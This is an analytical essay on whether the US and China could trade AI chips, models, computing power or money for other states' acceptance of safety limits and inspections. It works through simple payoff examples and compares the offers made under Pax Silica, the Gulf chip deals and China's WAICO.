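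The bargain would be harder to enforce for AI than for nuclear power. A supplier can withhold the fresh fuel that a reactor needs, but once a recipient has a model's weights, it can run them without the supplier and pass on copies. Reactors can also run on uranium that is too weakly enriched for a bomb. The closest equivalent in AI is a system that does only one job, such as reading X-rays. A general model that can read X-rays can also help someone plan a cyberattack.

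### What states could share, and who would decide

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes three things that states or companies could share. The table lists some of the schemes it discusses and the bodies that would probably control them.

| What they share | Possible schemes | Who would decide who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| The means to build AI | A shared pool of computing power, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN; subsidised cloud computing; training for engineers | The states that pay for the pool, or an international body |
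| Use of advanced models | Lower prices in poor countries; subsidies; loans to buy a supplier's AI | AI companies and their governments |
| Profits | Donations above a profit threshold; foreign aid paid from taxes on AI; an international fund that owns shares in AI companies | A trust, national parliaments or the fund's board |

Most of these could be given purely as aid, but O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, makes them part of a bargain. Members would regulate their own frontier AI to prevent catastrophes, and those that gained most from it would share the benefits. They would also keep advanced chips and large amounts of cloud computing from states outside the agreement, so that nobody could profit from ignoring the rules. A member that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing its supplies.

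Another proposal would create a joint body to buy or develop AI systems and distribute them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) calls this body a Frontier AI Collaborative. More speculatively, the paper suggests offering membership to states that accept stricter regulation or limits on military AI.

O'Keefe wants recipients to say from the start which benefits would attract them. Many have had little say so far. According to a UN survey that Dennis and colleagues cite, 118 countries belonged to none of seven recent international AI initiatives, and only the members of the G7 belonged to all of them. Even a fair forum would have to settle awkward questions, such as whether to divide computing power equally between countries or by population. Dividing it by population would give India a far larger share than an equal split would, and Fiji a far smaller one.

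### Whether the bargain would hold

A recipient will keep its promise of restraint only if it values the access and the supplier can withdraw it. The supplier also has to be sure it isn't equipping a new rival.

A country should accept inspections in exchange for a model only if the model's advantage over the country's next-best choice outweighs the burden of inspections. Suppose an American model is worth 10 a year to a country and inspections reduce that by 4. With no other model available, the country gains 6 and should accept. But if it can download a Chinese model worth 7, the American one adds only 3, which is less than the 4 it would lose to inspections, so it should refuse.

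Poor countries may value access to AI models less than the suppliers expect. In January 2025, a ChatGPT subscription cost at least a fifth of average yearly income in low-income countries, according to Dennis and colleagues, and about a third of the world's people had no reliable internet connection. Such countries might restrict their AI in return for power lines and networks, but not for free access to a chatbot that few of their citizens could use.

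China is the recipient whose restraint would matter most to the United States. Chinese companies have ordered few H200 chips, so an offer of slightly better ones might not persuade Beijing to admit inspectors.

A supplier can easily cut off rented computing power, but it is difficult to take back chips. Suppose a supplier sends 10,000 chips a year for five years. A recipient that breaks the rules after the first year keeps 10,000 chips and loses the remaining 40,000. After the fourth year it keeps 40,000 and loses only 10,000, so the threat to stop deliveries weakens as more chips arrive. O'Keefe warns that a state could leave the agreement and keep its chips and model weights.

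Sharing can also make the recipient more willing to race. In the earlier calculation of a two-state race, a state with a 20 per cent chance of winning expected −2 from racing, so it would accept an agreement worth 10. If the agreement supplies chips that raise its chance to 40 per cent, it can expect 16 from racing and does better to take the chips, leave the agreement and race. Dennis and colleagues report a similar effect in some formal models of AI competition. They also point out that sharing can make a race less intense by making it less harmful to lose.

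Money meets these tests best. Every government values it, a donor can stop the next payment, and it adds less directly to a rival's AI than chips do. The main problem is getting anyone to pay. In 2023 only five of 31 wealthy countries met the UN target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid. OpenAI capped its investors' returns and planned to give any returns above the cap to a non-profit, but later dropped the cap.

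### The offers of 2025 and 2026

Both the United States and China have offered AI technology or training to other countries. The table compares their main offers.

| Offer | What recipients get | What the supplier wants | Who has joined | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI export programme, from July 2025 | Packages of chips, models, security and applications, some with US government finance | Customers, and compliance with US export controls | American companies apply in groups and propose countries to sell to | Ordinary export checks |
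| Gulf chip deals, from May 2025 | Advanced American chips for large data centres | Investment in the United States, and protection against chips reaching China | The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia | Security and reporting conditions on chip sales |
| Pax Silica, from December 2025 | A promise of access for "trusted partners" | Secure supply chains and help in protecting sensitive technology | 24 countries, the EU and Taiwan | None of AI development; cargo checks planned |
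| China's action plan and training offers, from July 2025 | Technical cooperation and 5,000 training places over five years | Support for its approach to AI governance | Open to developing countries | None announced |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), founded July 2026 | A forum for cooperation on AI and its governance | Agreement to its founding principles | 29 founding members | None announced |

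None of these offers limits how powerful an AI system the recipient may build. Under the American offers, the recipient is instead asked to keep the technology away from China.

President Trump ordered the export programme in July 2025. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who leads Pax Silica, has said the United States must ensure "American-led systems are the global default", according to the Hudson Institute. A government with that aim wants as many customers as possible, so it has reason to avoid conditions that would send them to other suppliers.

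The Gulf deals come closest to conditional sharing. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. Running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, that many chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month. The department announced no limit on the models the companies could train. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) had wanted safeguards to stop the two countries from overtaking America's lead in computing power. Reports on how a buyer uses its chips could later support a limit on training, but so far they seem meant mainly to prevent smuggling.

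In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, members of Pax Silica say only that they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners". The United States and nine other members signed a second text in San Francisco on 15 November 2026, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces in full. This second text defines the technologies and infrastructure they want to protect and sets out plans for working groups, including one on AI security. Neither text provides for inspections.

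Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan in the group, and notes complaints that it is non-binding and centred on the United States. Counts vary, and reports conflict on whether the Philippines has joined. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed it as a member in June, but *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026) reported in November that it had yet to sign.

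The group's closest equivalent to monitoring is Pax Pass, a scheme Helberg announced in June to speed up AI-related cargo through Panama. It would approve shippers in advance and verify what they send. The resulting records could help show where equipment went, but not how it was used.

Membership doesn't guarantee access to chips either. The United States released its November chip rule within a day of the San Francisco signing, and the rule sets licence requirements for two of the signatories, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

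In response to the San Francisco text, China's foreign ministry said there should be no "forming exclusive groupings" over AI (Tseng, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*, 2026). China has its own group, WAICO, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025 along with an action plan for international cooperation and technology sharing. A year later, 29 countries founded it in Shanghai, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) says the founding agreement aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but the article doesn't mention any way to check that members' AI is safe.

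At the same conference, President Xi Jinping promised the 5,000 training places, which come to fewer than eight a year for each of some 130 developing countries if spread evenly. He also sought cooperation with the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). Dodge and Hochberg see WAICO as a way for Beijing to set the rules, speed up the flow of technology to itself and delay the leader in AI. That may be one of its aims, but WAICO can't delay American companies because the United States hasn't joined it.

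China's most valuable offer is probably its open-weight models, which its companies publish for their own reasons. They are attractive because anyone can use them without joining WAICO, but China can't withdraw them, so it can't trade access to them for restraint.

### A defensive model for a rival

A state can also benefit from sharing technology that reduces danger. Dennis and colleagues suggest sharing AI for cyber defence, because attacks spread across borders. They note that the United States already gives China tracking data to help prevent satellite collisions. But unlike a collision warning, which is of little use to an attacker, a model that finds software flaws can help both attackers and defenders.

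Suppose the United States offered Chinese banks and hospitals a model like Claude Mythos to find flaws in their software, and China promised to use it only for defence. If China received the weights, it could copy them and remove the safeguards. If Anthropic ran the model in America, Chinese organisations would have to send their software there, and American intelligence might learn about the flaws before anyone repaired them. A jointly guarded data centre might solve both problems, but nobody has built one. Even there, an inspector would struggle to tell whether users were looking for flaws to repair or to exploit.

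The danger would depend on when China got the model. Say the model can find 100 serious flaws in software that both countries use. If American defenders have repaired 20 by the time China gets it, China could exploit up to 80, but if they have repaired 90, it could exploit at most ten. Waiting makes sharing safer but also less useful to China, which might have a similar model by the time most of the repairs are finished.

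Since 2021, Chinese law has required software suppliers to report flaws in their products to a government ministry within 48 hours. A Chinese company that used the model honestly would therefore give its government an early list of flaws, some of which might also exist in American systems.

It would be safer for American companies to run the model themselves and send fixes to the makers of widely used software, including Chinese companies. Both countries would be better protected, and neither would need to trust the other's promises. But the United States would gain no leverage over China's own AI, because it could withhold only future fixes, which also protect Americans.

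### Access that can stop overnight

An ally worries more about losing access to a model overnight than about what it might do with the model. Foreign users of Anthropic's newest models lost access this way in June 2026.

Suppose an American model is worth 10 a year more to an ally than the alternatives, and a sudden suspension would cost it 60. If the ally thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a suspension each year, the model is still worth having:

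10 − 0.1 × 60 = 4

The ally could also pay 3 a year for a backup, such as an open-weight model on its own computers, that cuts the loss from a suspension to 20. It then does slightly better:

10 − 3 − 0.1 × 20 = 5

If a second suspension led the ally to raise its estimate to 20 per cent, it would be 2 worse off using the American model without a backup than not using it. With the backup, it would still gain 3.

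The ally therefore has good reason to accept the model and prepare for its loss. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere described much the same policy to Axios, saying that governments will join Pax Silica, use American technology where they can, and "build around what we can't". But every backup weakens the supplier's threat. In the example, the United States can inflict a loss of 60 on an ally without a backup, but only 20 on an ally with one. Each suspension for reasons unrelated to an agreement gives allies more reason to build backups, which makes later threats to enforce the agreement less effective.

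A written agreement could limit the reasons for suspension and require notice. O'Keefe suggests that a formal agreement could restrain the most powerful members from acting alone. The United States would probably refuse to wait before suspending access to a model it thought had become dangerous, but it might accept a rule that an emergency suspension ends after a few days unless a joint committee renews it. Hospitals and power companies could keep a restricted version during the suspension. The ally would still depend on the United States to obey the rule.

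Some allies also limit what they will trade. In July 2026 the European Commission was preparing a technology dialogue with Washington that would cover frontier models and chips. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told Axios that the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". An American offer that required Europe to weaken its AI rules would therefore meet resistance even if access were secure.

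### How smaller states see dependence

Chatham House finds that many developing countries care more about getting infrastructure, data and computing power than about writing their own AI rules. Worry about access has also made middle powers less keen on strict regulation. These countries might readily accept conditions in return for access, including bad ones. Dennis and colleagues warn that a powerful state could restrict a technology that markets would have spread anyway, then offer to lift the restriction in return for concessions.

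The nuclear bargain has left some resentment. Countries without nuclear weapons accepted inspections, while the five recognised powers kept their arsenals. O'Keefe says some people in developing countries think the promised benefits fell short. An AI agreement that inspected recipients but exempted American and Chinese laboratories would invite the same complaint.

Governments that join Pax Silica often say that joining makes them less dependent. When India signed in February 2026, Helberg called the signing a refusal of "weaponised dependency" (Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*). Israel uses the term "Collaborative Sovereignty" to mean that members protect their technology together and rely less on outside suppliers, according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*. A member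 with something the others need, such as Israel's expertise in cyber defence, can make this claim more convincingly than one that mainly provides land.

The Philippine government has proposed an industrial centre of about 1,620 hectares to support electronics manufacturing. Opponents fear that it will damage the environment and displace farming and fishing communities, which had little part in negotiating the deal behind it.

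Some states deal with both powers. Kazakhstan is a founding member of WAICO, and The National also lists it as a member of Pax Silica. Having two suppliers protects a country's independence, because it is harder to cut off and can ask each supplier for easier terms, but it also makes it harder for either supplier to insist on inspections. A country that dislikes American conditions on AI can download a Chinese model without agreeing to inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided this problem with nuclear technology by drafting the Non-Proliferation Treaty together, and by the late 1970s both required inspections of the main nuclear equipment they exported.
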